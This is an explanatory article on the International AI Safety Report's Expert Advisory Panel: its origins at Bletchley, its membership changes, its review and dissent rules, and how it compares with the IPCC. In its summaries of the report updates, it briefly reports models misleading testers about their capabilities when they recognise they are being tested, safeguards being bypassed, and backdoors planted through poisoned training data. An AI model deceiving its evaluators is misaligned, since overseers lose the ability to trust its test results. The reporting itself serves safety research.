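# The Expert Advisory Panel of the International AI Safety Report, 2023–2026

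## How the panel was created and who has sat on it

The Expert Advisory Panel is a group of people nominated by governments and international organisations to advise on the International AI Safety Report. The Report is a series of publications on general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. It summarises research on what these systems can do, their risks and how to manage those risks. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the Report. Independent researchers write the drafts, panel members comment on them, and Bengio decides on the final wording. About 30 countries have one seat each on the panel, as do the European Union, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a policy body of mostly rich countries.

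By February 2026 the series had five publications: an interim report in May 2024, the first full report on 29 January 2025, two short "key updates" in October and November 2025, and a second full edition on 3 February 2026.

### The Bletchley mandate

The panel traces back to the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, 28 countries and the EU agreed a joint statement on "frontier" AI, roughly meaning systems that match or exceed the most capable ones of the time. In the statement, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they resolved to build a shared, evidence-based understanding of the risks, keep it current as capabilities grew, and support an international network of safety research. The Declaration does not mention a report or an advisory panel.

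Both appeared a day later, in a statement by the summit's chair. According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the countries at Bletchley had agreed to support an "international, independent and inclusive" report on frontier AI. Its writers would summarise existing research instead of producing new findings, point out where more research was needed, make no policy recommendations, and publish before the next summit. A panel of representatives "from countries attending the Summit and other partner countries" would advise on the work, and the UK would provide a Secretariat.

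The governments agreed to support a report, but the statement did not oblige them to pay for it, accept its findings or act on them. In a summary of the summit, the UK government wrote that all countries present welcomed "the UK's initiative". The phrase is accurate, because the UK commissioned the Chair and staffed the Secretariat, and the Crown still owned the copyright in 2026.

The UK commissioned Bengio as host. The government introduced him as a winner of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, and a member of the UN's Scientific Advisory Board. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio commissioned by the UK* also lists his posts at the university and at Mila, the Montreal AI institute he founded. The government's statement does not mention a search or other candidates. Bengio's UN connection was at least convenient, since the government wanted the Report to complement work already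 under way at the UN and the OECD.

Three months later, on 1 February 2024, Bengio and the UK's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced a panel of 32 members. The UK government's announcement, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, also gave the project a new name, the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety. The government also published principles and procedures that drew on practice at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science.

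On its page for the first full report, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the UK government said it would run the Secretariat until the participating countries settled on a long-term international home, and that Bengio would stay on as Chair for 2025. A year later, the Secretariat was still in the UK and Bengio was still Chair.

### The Chair, the writers and the advisers

Several groups with easily confused names work on the Report. The UK government's principles and procedures, *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), give the Chair ultimate responsibility and the final say on the Report's scope, writers and text. The Chair appoints the writing group, which drafts the Report, and the senior advisers, who are leading researchers and guide the writers. Governments and international organisations appoint the Expert Advisory Panel.

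The Secretariat helps to recruit writers, works with governments to form the panel, convenes the panel's meetings, collects members' comments and coordinates the edits that follow. Most of its staff work at the UK's AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. The rest, five of the 14 staff in the 2026 edition, work at Mila, the institute that the Chair founded.

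Governments choose only about a third of the people named on the Report. The contributor list in Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) has 96 names: Bengio, 30 people on the writing side, 32 senior advisers and 33 panel members. The UK government's press release, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, refers to 100 experts "put forward by 30 countries" and the three organisations, which overstates the governments' part roughly threefold. Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has a similar proportion, with 32 panel members among its 92 authors.

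A senior adviser's nationality does not mean that their country nominated them, because the Chair chooses the advisers himself. China nominated Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences to the panel, but Bengio chose Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both of Tsinghua University in Beijing, as senior advisers who represent only themselves. The 2026 edition has no panel member from the United States, though its senior advisers include Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton and several others at American institutions.

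### How governments nominate

Each government picks its own member. The February 2024 rules cover selection in one sentence, which provides that nominations from nations determine who takes part. The rules set no qualifications or term of office, do not bar serving officials, and give the Chair and the Secretariat no explicit power to reject a nominee.

The choices have varied a good deal. The Jersey Evening Post's *International expert panel for AI Safety report unveiled* highlighted Japan's member, Hiroaki Kitano, chief technology officer of Sony, and Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy. The United States chose Saif Khan, an adviser to the Secretary of Commerce. Spain's member, Nuria Oliver, directs the research institute ELLIS Alicante, which announced her appointment in *Nuria Oliver joins International Scientific Expert Advisory Panel on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). The Philippines'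 information technology department nominated Dominic Ligot of the data company CirroLytix, as SAMENA Trends (2025) reported.

The panel's members also vary in seniority. *An International AI Panel* (2024), a blog post by Stephen Arnold, reproduces part of the first membership list. The British member on it is Angela McLean, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, while the member for the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Marwan Alserkal, is a senior research analyst in the cabinet ministry.

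Governments may also replace their members. The rules call for a review of the panel's membership after each AI Safety Summit. Besides advising, members "will share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries", according to the UK government's membership notice of July 2025, *International AI Safety Report*. An official with access to a minister may be better placed to do that than a professor.

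### Counting the seats

Descriptions of the panel often use the number 30, but it does not always refer to the same things. The statement of 2 November 2023 ends with 30 names, those of 29 countries and the EU. The 2024 panel had 32 seats, held by members from 30 countries, the EU and the UN. New Zealand was the country added to the 29 in the statement.

New Zealand did not attend the Bletchley Summit, as RNZ reported in *A.I safety commitment signed by 29 countries, NZ not present at summit* (2023). The rules are therefore slightly inaccurate in providing for 31 representatives "from each nation present at the Bletchley Summit", plus one from the UN. The press release of the same day uses the more accurate word "invited", as do later official notices.

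Two of the 30 nominating countries, New Zealand and Mexico, had not joined the Bletchley Declaration when the summit ended. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024. In the government's *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety*, the technology minister, Judith Collins, presented this as following on from a ministerial statement that the country had signed in Seoul that May. New Zealand's nominee, Gill Jolly, had appeared in the interim report before New Zealand joined the declaration.

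Mexico is missing from the Declaration's list of countries "represented" on 1 November but appears in the list under the same heading on 2 November. The UK government's February 2025 update of the Declaration records New Zealand's accession but still omits Mexico. Mexico has nonetheless had a panel member in every edition, so a seat has never depended on signing the Declaration. Donelan and Bengio did not distinguish between the two in February 2024, when they both described the panel's countries as those that had agreed to the Declaration.

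The OECD joined next. The original rules gave it no seat, and the May 2024 list includes no OECD member, but by January 2025 Jerry Sheehan, its director for science, technology and innovation, sat on the panel. The panel then had 33 seats, for 30 countries and three organisations. In the 2026 edition it is back to 32, with 29 countries and the same three organisations.

Readers of the 2026 edition could easily miss that drop. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the panel as having nominees from "over 30 countries and international organisations", which is correct only because it counts the two groups together. PR Newswire's press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), used nearly the same words. Someone who stops reading at "countries" will think the panel has grown, when it has lost a country. The edition's abstract lists the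 countries and organisations separately: "29 nations, the UN, the OECD, and the EU".

The panel's mix of countries comes from the guest list of a British summit. Of the 30 countries in the 2024 panel, 11 are in Asia and the Middle East (counting Türkiye there), nine in Europe, three in Africa and three in Latin America; the others are the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Six EU members have their own seats, and the other 21 share only the EU's joint seat. The members come from all the inhabited continents, as ELLIS Alicante said, though three seats are few for the whole of Africa.

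### Officials, researchers and industry

Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), the interim report, lists an affiliation for each of the panel's 32 members. Sorting the members by affiliation can help show how far this is a panel of scientists and how far it is a panel of governments.

Fifteen were serving officials, meaning they worked for a ministry, a government agency, a government science adviser's office or an international organisation. They included McLean, Khan at the US Department of Commerce, Gill at the UN, Canada's chief science adviser Mona Nemer, and Juha Heikkilä of the European Commission. Fourteen were academics or worked for research bodies, including Yi Zeng, Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and Antonio Krüger of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. The other three came from industry: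 Kitano, Ligot and Mexico's José Ramón López Portillo, then at the company Q Element.

Some panel members could be classed as either officials or researchers. Ireland's Ciarán Seoighe worked for the state's research funding agency, Haroon Sheikh for a council that advises the Dutch government, and Crystal Rugege for Rwanda's national centre on AI policy, while Oleksii Molchanovskyi chaired Ukraine's expert committee on AI. This report counts all four as researchers. Counting them as officials would give 19 officials and ten researchers. Working at a research body does not prove independence from the state either, since the Chinese Academy of Sciences is a state institution.

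Some members' affiliations changed while they were on the panel. Between the interim report and the full report of January 2025, Italy's Andrea Monti went from a university affiliation to one as legal expert for an undersecretary of state. Monti's new post and the OECD's seat gave officials a narrow majority, 17 of 33. Australia's Bronwyn Fox was chief scientist of CSIRO, the national research agency, when the Gradient Institute's *Bill Simpson-Young appointed to AI Expert Group* mentioned the panel role, but had moved to the University of New South Wales by January 2025.

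The day after the launch, Arnold noted that nobody on the list came from Facebook, Google, Microsoft or OpenAI, and that academics and political "professionals" dominated it. The membership count confirms this. Large AI developers comment on the Report as outside reviewers. Sony is the only big technology company to have had an employee on the panel.

### Changes of membership

The panel has been fairly stable. Of the 32 people on the May 2024 list, 24 are on every later list. The table shows the nine seats that changed, including the OECD's. It draws on the contributor lists of the interim report and the January 2025 report, the UK government's notice of 4 July 2025, and the author list of the 2026 edition.

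| Seat | May 2024 | January 2025 | July 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Bronwyn Fox | Bronwyn Fox | Awaiting nomination | Liming Zhu |
| France | Guillaume Avrin | Guillaume Avrin | Guillaume Avrin | Jonathan Collas* |
| Ireland | Ciarán Seoighe | Ciarán Seoighe | Ciarán Seoighe | Aoife McLysaght* |
| Kenya | Mary Kerema (interim) | Nusu Mwamanzi | Mary Kerema | Mary Kerema |
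| OECD | No seat | Jerry Sheehan | Audrey Plonk | Audrey Plonk |
| Philippines | Dominic Ligot | Dominic Ligot | Awaiting nomination | Leandro Angelo Aguirre* |
| UAE | Marwan Alserkal | Marwan Alserkal | Noora AlMalek | Noora AlMalek |
| UK | Angela McLean | Chris Johnson | Chris Johnson | Chris Johnson |
| US | Saif Khan | Saif Khan | Abby Warren | No member |

The asterisks in the table mark members whose countries are inferred. The 2026 author list gives the panel's 32 names without their countries. Twenty-eight of them were already in the July 2025 notice, and the Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) confirms Liming Zhu, a research director at CSIRO's Data61, as Australia's member. That leaves three new names and three countries without a known member. The table pairs them in the most natural way, based only on elimination and the names themselves.

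The July 2025 notice lists Kyoung Mu Lee, the South Korean member, as "Technical Adviser to the Honourable Minister of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy", the same title it gives Nigeria's member, Olubunmi Ajala, three rows higher. The interim report and the January 2025 report both place Lee in the engineering department of Seoul National University, so someone at the UK government apparently copied Ajala's title into Lee's row.

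It is hard to tell whether the changes came from the reviews that the rules prescribe. Six of the nine seats changed hands or fell vacant between January and July 2025, a period that includes the February summit in Paris, as one would expect if governments were reviewing their nominees. But France and Ireland replaced their members between July 2025 and the publication of the 2026 edition, when no summit took place. The public record is also incomplete. The update history of the UK government page that hosts the list, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), shows only one revision after February 2024. It was made in July 2025, five months after the new British and Kenyan members and the OECD's seat had appeared in print.

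Ordinary turnover in government jobs probably explains some of the changes. Officials held five of the eight original seats that changed, and an official's place on the panel may go with the post. But Britain seems to have deliberately moved its seat from the adviser to the whole government to Chris Johnson, chief scientific adviser at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. That department publishes the Report, and the Secretariat uses its address.

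The American seat passed from Khan, a technology adviser, to Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel at the same department, some time in the first half of 2025. The first key update, in October 2025, still described a panel of 30 countries (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), as did the second, in November (Bengio and colleagues, 2025). By the time the 2026 edition came out about ten weeks later, the American seat was gone and the number of countries had fallen to 29. The United States declined to back that edition.

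## How the panel reviews drafts and handles disagreement

### From first draft to final text

The panel influences the Report by commenting on drafts. Under the UK government's principles and procedures of February 2024, panel members meet at least twice while a report is being prepared, with the Chair presiding. The Secretariat collects their comments and coordinates the edits. The Chair and the Secretariat then try to bring the members to a consensus on the content, and if the meetings end without one, the Chair decides. The members then receive a near-final version, and any member who still disagrees may have the objection printed in the Report, in a footnote or an appendix.

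The rules do not define consensus, provide for a vote or specify how long members have to read a draft. They also do not require anyone to answer the panel's comments in writing or to publish them, although one of the general principles is that the process should be "open and publicly known", apart from anything governments keep confidential. Outsiders can therefore see who sat on the panel and read the final text, but usually cannot see what members asked for during drafting.

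In his foreword to the interim report of May 2024, Bengio thanked the panel for comments that first shaped the report's scope and later covered the full draft. He wrote in a closing note that the short time available had forced difficult decisions about procedure and scope.

By 2026, the panel was reviewing drafts alongside many more people. According to Bengio and colleagues, outside specialists now read early drafts. The panel, the senior advisers and representatives of industry and civil society then review a consolidated draft, and the writers and the Chair incorporate feedback "where appropriate". For the interim report, Bengio had excluded companies to avoid conflicts of interest and had consulted only a few civil society groups. The 2026 edition thanks 48 outside organisations, 18 of them companies. Unlike the other reviewers, panel members still have the right under the 2024 rules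 to see the near-final text and print a dissent.

### What the panel cannot do

Because the Chair has the final say, the panel has little formal power. It cannot choose the writers or senior advisers or set the scope, and it cannot veto a sentence even if every member objects. It also cannot use the Report to recommend policy, because the rules bar policy recommendations. Bengio wrote in his blog post *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that the interim report makes none, "as requested".

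Some official descriptions suggest a stronger role. On its page for Bengio's interim report, the UK government wrote that the panel had overseen the work. Under the rules, the Chair oversees the Report "from beginning to end", the Secretariat oversees the administration, and the panel advises. Someone who oversees a project can normally stop it or order corrections, and the panel can do neither. The panel oversaw the work only in the loose sense that members watched it and commented on it.

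Bengio also overstated the countries' part. In the UK government's press release of February 2024, he said that the countries behind the Bletchley Declaration would "all have a hand in its writing". The rules published the same day let their nominees review the text but not write it. The government was more accurate on its page for the full report by Bengio and colleagues, where it wrote that the panel "supported" the Chair.

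The panel lacks final authority over the report's content, but how the Chair and the writers divide that authority is less clear. The rules give the final say to the Chair alone, whereas Bengio's interim report states that the writers, led by the Chair, "collectively had full discretion over its content". Later editions use nearly the same phrase. Both statements can be true if the Chair shares his authority with the writers he has picked.

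### Whether the 2024 rules still apply

The UK government wrote the rules on organisation and disputes to cover only the report's "first two iterations", which became the interim report and the full report of January 2025. The document containing the rules also calls for a review and an update before any further reports.

The UK government's page for the rules shows no such update, since its only revision concerned the membership list. The page refers to a future second publication and still presents the 2024 document as the way the Report works, including the right to have dissent noted. The government therefore seems to have applied the old rules to the 2026 edition without formally renewing them. The rules do not mention short updates, so the two key updates of late 2025 fit them even less well than the 2026 edition does.

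This probably makes little difference while the Chair and the panel work well together. But if a member had insisted on printing an objection in the 2026 edition and the Chair had refused, a strict reading of the rules would have favoured the Chair.

### Ireland's objections

The interim report has a page headed "Differing views" with two numbered entries, both from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's member. The report notes no differing views from the other 31 members.

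Seoighe's first objection was that the report's general tone was "excessively negative". He accepted that the report describes the future of AI as open, but he thought its language could suggest that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that this could weaken its effect on policymakers.

In his closing note, directly before this page, Bengio wrote that a balanced discussion of capabilities and risks had been especially important to him. This partly answers Seoighe, although the note does not mention him or promise a change of tone.

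Part of Seoighe's complaint was about the report's assigned scope. The interim report covers risks and states that it does not try to assess all of AI's benefits. His narrower point is harder to dismiss, because policymakers who think nothing will help have little reason to act. By January 2025 he was defending the focus on risk himself, explaining in Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025) that the aim had been to ask what can go wrong.

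The second entry on the page lists Seoighe's requests for future versions of the report. He wanted an assessment of how generative AI affects education, democratic processes and the information people receive. He also wanted the report to cover regulatory approaches as well as technical ones. This came close to the ban on policy recommendations, though a report can describe regulation without recommending any. Finally, he asked for an explanation of how human rights assessments can reduce risks before anyone develops or deploys an AI system, and called their absence "a significant omission".

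In his note, Bengio concedes more on coverage than on tone. He admits that many important issues were missing or treated only briefly, and he promises more coverage of the environment and the global "AI divide" (unequal access to AI's benefits), but not of human rights.

Seoighe was nevertheless satisfied. He told Silicon Republic that Ireland had raised objections about human rights in earlier drafts and that "the team in the UK" had addressed them in later versions. He described himself as a conduit for Ireland's AI experts and named Barry O'Sullivan of University College Cork, Susan Leavy of University College Dublin and Alan Smeaton of Dublin City University. Evidently, one panel member can pass on comments from several specialists, although the rules do not mention this.

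Leavy, an AI ethicist, also gained her own role in the report. Seoighe said that Leavy had joined the core writing group, but the January 2025 report lists her as a senior adviser. The interim report does not list her as a contributor, so Bengio brought her in after Ireland had objected. Seoighe mentioned Ireland's objection and Leavy's appointment together without saying that one led to the other.

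It is harder to establish how much the text changed. The main evidence is what Seoighe, himself a contributor, said just after publication. The January 2025 report has sections on bias and privacy, as the interim report did, but none on human rights, so any change must be in other sections. Seoighe also described a more modest goal in the interview than he had in 2024. He said Ireland had just wanted a reference to the impact on individuals and their rights, whereas he had earlier asked for the report to discuss rights assessments.

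Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to emerging risks, those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and left broader concerns such as human rights, fairness and privacy to other assessments, including that of the UN Scientific Panel. Bengio wrote in his foreword that the narrowing followed "extensive consultation", but he did not say what the panel had advised.

### Dissent after 2024

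Neither the January 2025 report nor the 2026 edition has a "Differing views" section. The rules also allow objections in footnotes, so the missing section does not prove that every member agreed. The writers may have settled more objections before the final draft, as Seoighe's account suggests they did with Ireland's. Members who work for a ministry may also hesitate to record a disagreement under their name and country.

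The contributors to the January 2025 report wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". They made this statement collectively, so it does not show whether any government's nominee disputed the text.

### "Technical feedback only"

Official accounts of the panel's role became more guarded in late 2025. The contributor list of the January 2025 report states only who nominated the panel. In October, *First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) added that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and that neither the Report nor the panel endorses any policy or regulatory approach. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) repeated both statements in November, and the 2026 edition kept them.

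The panel could only ever advise, so it lost no formal power. But "technical" doesn't cover all the advice that members gave in 2024. Comments that shape a report's scope are not purely technical, and Seoighe's objection to the tone was not technical at all. The panel may now do less than it did, but it is more likely that the sentence understates its role, because Bengio still credits the nominees with "guidance" in his foreword to the 2026 edition.

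The new wording comes with no explanation. It may be meant to protect governments, because readers could take a nominee's name near the front of the Report as a sign that the nominee's government agrees with it. Three months before the first key update, the UK government still expected members to promote the findings in their home countries. A ministry can promote the findings without endorsing any policy response. The press release that PR Newswire carried in February 2026 used looser wording, describing the Report as "backed by" the panel.

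### How the IPCC does it

The IPCC, whose practice the 2024 rules drew on, also avoids policy recommendations, but its member governments have a much larger say. According to an IPCC fact sheet (2024), governments discuss each summary for policymakers line by line until they agree on it, in consultation with the scientists who drafted it. They endorse the much longer underlying report as a whole.

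The table compares the panel's 2024 rules with the procedures of the IPCC (2013) and, for unresolved objections, with the principles of the IPCC.

| Matter | International AI Safety Report | IPCC assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Chair decides | Governments agree on it |
| Writers | Chair appoints them | Elected bureaux select them, partly from governments' lists |
| Time for government review | No minimum | Normally at least eight weeks |
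| Comments on drafts | No duty to publish | Published with the authors' replies |
| Final wording of the summary | Chair decides | Governments approve each line |
| Unresolved objections | Panel member may have them printed | Explained and, on request, recorded |

The International AI Safety Report and the IPCC are most alike in how they handle dissent. IPCC authors also have to record scientifically valid views that do not fit the consensus, according to slides by IPCC chair Jim Skea, published by the European scientists' network ENSSER (2025).

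The IPCC also issues shorter "technical papers", which resemble the AI Report more than the IPCC's main assessments do. Governments review these papers but do not approve them. If the text does not adequately reflect views from the final government review, a footnote can record them. The IPCC's elected Bureau decides whether a footnote is necessary, whereas under the AI Report's rules the member who objects decides.

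The AI Report's design clearly allows faster publication. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), which proposes a similar role for a large AI conference, counts six IPCC assessments in 37 years. Bengio's team produced five publications in less than two years. Line-by-line approval accounts for only a little of the difference. Bose and Bomzan (2023), in *Contentious issues during IPCC’s Synthesis Report approval*, reported that governments took from Monday to Sunday to approve a 36-page summary in March 2023, and finished more than 48 hours late. That is still short compared with the years that an assessment takes. The earlier rounds of review take longer. Only 15 weeks separated the panel's launch from the interim report, and one eight-week government review would have taken more than half of that time.

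The Chair's authority also makes late changes easier. After work on the text of the January 2025 report ended on 5 December 2024, OpenAI released strong test results for a new model, and Bengio added a note about them in his own name. If governments had already approved a summary, changing it would have required their agreement.

The AI Report is also better protected from governments that dislike its findings, because no government can insert a false sentence or remove a true one. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* describes the same 2023 IPCC meeting, at which delegates from 195 nations argued over edits. It concludes that large emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, succeeded in weakening the message. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, the IPCC's scientists can veto changes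 that do not reflect the scientific consensus, though the IPCC's procedures require only that the lead authors "should be consulted". Such a check works better against the addition of a false sentence than against the removal of a true one.

That independence depends heavily on Bengio, who chairs the meetings where members object, rules on their objections and is responsible for the text they are objecting to. The IPCC spreads these jobs out. Each chapter normally has two to four review editors, who may not edit material they wrote or reviewed themselves.

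The AI Report is weakest on government commitment. De Pryck and Hulme (2022) argue in *Governmental Approval* that approval makes states active participants in an IPCC assessment and gives them ownership of its content. A government that has agreed to every line of a summary cannot easily dismiss it later. The AI panel doesn't ask governments for this agreement, so a government can distance itself from the Report without contradicting anything it has approved, as the United States did in 2026.

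It may be impossible to fully shield an assessment body from commercial and geopolitical pressure while keeping the legitimacy that broad participation brings. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the record of an expert workshop, describes this difficulty and treats it as at least as much a political problem as a technical one.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* falls between the two designs. It would have experts draft an annual report and a separate advisory council review it. The council could add dissenting footnotes, as the AI panel's members can, but it could also change the wording if two-thirds of its members supported an amendment. It would aim to approve the final report by consensus, with a two-thirds vote as the fallback, so no single member could hold up publication. However, the experts would lose the "complete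 independence" that Bengio said had been important to him in his foreword to the interim report.

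## What the panel's reports said, from 2024 to 2026

The panel advised on three long reports, timed for international AI summits, and two key updates issued in between.

| Publication | Date | Contributors | Summit | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | 75 experts | Seoul | 13 kinds of risk from general-purpose AI |
| First full report | 29 January 2025 | 96 experts | Paris | The same 13, plus open-weight models |
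| First key update | October 2025 | 18 writers, 23 senior advisers and the panel | None | New capabilities and what they mean for risk |
| Second key update | November 2025 | 13 writers, 23 senior advisers and the panel | None | Technical safeguards and risk management |
| 2026 edition | 3 February 2026 | "Over 100" experts | India | Eight emerging risks |

The last figure is a little generous unless it includes the Secretariat's staff as well as the 92 authors.

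### The interim report and the first full report

The interim report described research on general-purpose AI as "not yet settled science". It sorted the risks into malicious use (such as scams and hacking), malfunctions (such as biased decisions) and systemic risks (such as harm to the labour market or the environment).

Their main finding about the future was that experts disagreed. Some thought a slowdown in AI progress was by far the most likely outcome, while others considered extremely rapid progress possible or even likely. The authors traced many disputes about severe risks to different expectations of how fast capabilities would grow and how society would respond. They also found limits in every technical method for reducing risk. For example, developers could do very little to explain why a model had produced a particular output.

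The UK government published the first full report eight months later, ahead of the AI Action Summit in Paris. It is more than twice as long as the interim report, with its conclusion starting on page 214 instead of page 83. The writers kept the 13 kinds of risk and added a discussion of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They found that models had become markedly better at programming and scientific reasoning since May 2024. Many companies were also investing in agents, AI systems that plan and act with little or no human oversight.

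The full report was already partly out of date when it appeared. In a late note about OpenAI's new model, o3, Bengio wrote that it outperformed many, but not all, human experts on some of the field's hardest tests, and that it had made a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test he had thought out of reach until recently. He told readers to keep in mind that AI had become more capable since the risk assessments were written, but added that there was no evidence yet of o3's real-world effects.

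### The key updates

The key updates gave the Report a regular way to cover developments like o3. The UK government published the first update in October 2025. In its foreword, Bengio wrote that AI was moving too quickly for an annual publication to keep up, since significant changes could happen within months or even weeks.

The first update's main finding was that recent progress had come largely from new training techniques and less from larger models. Developers were training models to work through problems step by step and letting them use more computing power on each answer. In July 2025, several models solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems, which met the gold-medal standard. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software engineering problems, the best score rose from about 40% in late 2024 to over 60%.

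The writers also explained why such scores can mislead. One analysis found that models' output overlapped word for word with SWE-bench Verified problems by up to 35%, a sign that the models had memorised some of them during training. On a coding test with less of this contamination, the best model solved 53% of the medium-difficulty tasks and none of the hard ones. In a few laboratory studies, models had also recognised that they were being tested and misled the testers about the models' capabilities or training objectives.

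In the second update, Bengio and colleagues found that safeguards were improving but still unreliable. Given ten attempts, skilled attackers could get past a model's defences about half the time. As few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data could make it misbehave in response to particular prompts. Developers were therefore layering safeguards in the hope that one would catch what another missed. At least 12 companies had safety frameworks, more than twice as many as at the start of the year. These documents describe the tests and protections that companies intend to adopt as their models improve.

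The updates filled less of the gap between editions than their purpose suggests. No update appeared for at least eight months after the January 2025 report, and then three publications came out within about four months.

### The 2026 edition and its narrower scope

The 2026 edition covers research published before December 2025. Bengio and colleagues found that capabilities were improving quickly but unevenly. Leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but still had trouble counting the objects in an image. Evidence of real-world harm was growing for several risks, including cyberattacks. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Testing models before release had become harder because more of them could distinguish tests from real use.

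The edition also says more about the future than earlier ones. The OECD developed four scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, from stagnation to acceleration. The Forecasting Research Institute helped forecast particular capabilities.

The biggest change was the move to emerging risks, which cut the number of risk sections from 13 to eight. A footnote lists bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright among the subjects that the 2025 report covered but the new edition does not. The sections on market concentration and the global divide in AI research and development are also gone. The one new section covers risks to human autonomy, such as people losing critical thinking skills because they rely on AI.

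Bengio wanted to leave broader subjects to other assessments, and he thought the Report's rigorous analysis could be especially valuable where uncertainty was high. The authors also pointed out that the Bletchley Declaration had drawn particular attention to safety risks at the frontier of AI.

Uncertainty explains only some of the choices of subject. The authors kept AI-generated media, even though they describe the evidence of harm from it as robust. The wish to avoid duplicating other assessments better explains why they dropped bias and privacy, which other bodies had good reason to study anyway.

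The narrowing also cut the sections on two topics that Bengio had promised in 2024 to cover more fully: the environment and the global AI divide. Both sections appear in the January 2025 report but not in the 2026 edition. Yet in his foreword to the 2026 edition, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw called fair access to computing power and data essential for India and the Global South.

### The evidence dilemma

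The authors concentrate on uncertain risks because of what they call the "evidence dilemma", in which AI capabilities grow quickly while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work or do harm, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to the risks. Bengio had described the same problem in his note on o3, writing that policymakers would often have to weigh benefits and risks without much scientific evidence.

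The International AI Safety Report does not say which mistake is worse, and the ban on policy recommendations would make that hard. The answer probably depends on how easily the mistake can be reversed. A government can repeal a reporting rule that turns out to be useless, though it may be slow to do so. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, as the 2026 edition points out, so the case for acting early is stronger for those models.

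Governments and companies can also decide now what they will do if a danger appears later. In his foreword, Vaishnaw mentions "if-then" safety commitments, under which a developer adds protections once a model reaches a certain capability level. The companies' safety frameworks work similarly. But this approach depends on tests that detect the danger in time, and the 2026 edition's findings give reason to doubt that they will.

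### Biological weapons in all five publications

The Report's treatment of biological weapons illustrates the dilemma. In May 2024, the Report covered them under "dual use science risks", meaning risks from research that can be used for both good and harm. Bengio and his co-authors wrote that AI-enabled biological attacks "could emerge" as capabilities advanced, and that researchers disagreed about how likely this was.

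The January 2025 report has a section called "Biological and chemical attacks". In his note on o3, Bengio wrote that earlier advances in science and programming had produced more evidence of biological risk. He had no information that could confirm or rule out major new risks from o3 itself.

The first key update, in October 2025, reported that several leading developers had released their most advanced models with extra safeguards against the misuse of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge. It described these safeguards as precautionary.

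A month later, Bengio and colleagues named the developers as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. After testing their models before release, the companies could not rule out that the models would help someone create biological weapons. In response, they reported stronger security, tighter controls on how people could use the models, and real-time monitoring.

The second update also covers ways to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. Developers can remove harmful material from the training data. This seems to work better against complex misuse, such as weapons development, than against simple misuse, such as offensive text. "Unlearning", which tries to make a finished model resistant to harmful changes, is more fragile. Researchers have reversed it by training an open-weight model on fewer than 100 examples.

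The 2026 edition is more specific about the danger. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems could supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions, and that developers could not rule out that these systems could meaningfully help novices. They added that it was still hard to judge how much material barriers would hinder someone who wanted such a weapon.

Over 21 months, the wording changed from a danger that might emerge to one that companies could not rule out. This is a real change, but an inconclusive test does not show that a model has helped anyone build a weapon. The last three publications also appear to draw on the same company decisions in 2025, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence. The companies handled the dilemma by adopting safeguards that might prove unnecessary, because proof of the danger might have come only with an attack.

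### How quickly an edition dates

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could "reliably" complete some coding tasks that would take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours. That is about 54 times the February figure, but the two figures almost certainly use different success rates.

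The November figure comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for general readers, calls METR's chart of these results a key reference for the Report. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the testers first estimate how long each task takes a skilled human, usually by paying people to attempt it. They then fit a curve that predicts an AI system's chance of success from that time. In simplified form, the curve is

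P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human completion time, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the "50% time horizon", the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which it succeeds four times out of five. Neither number measures how long the AI itself works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

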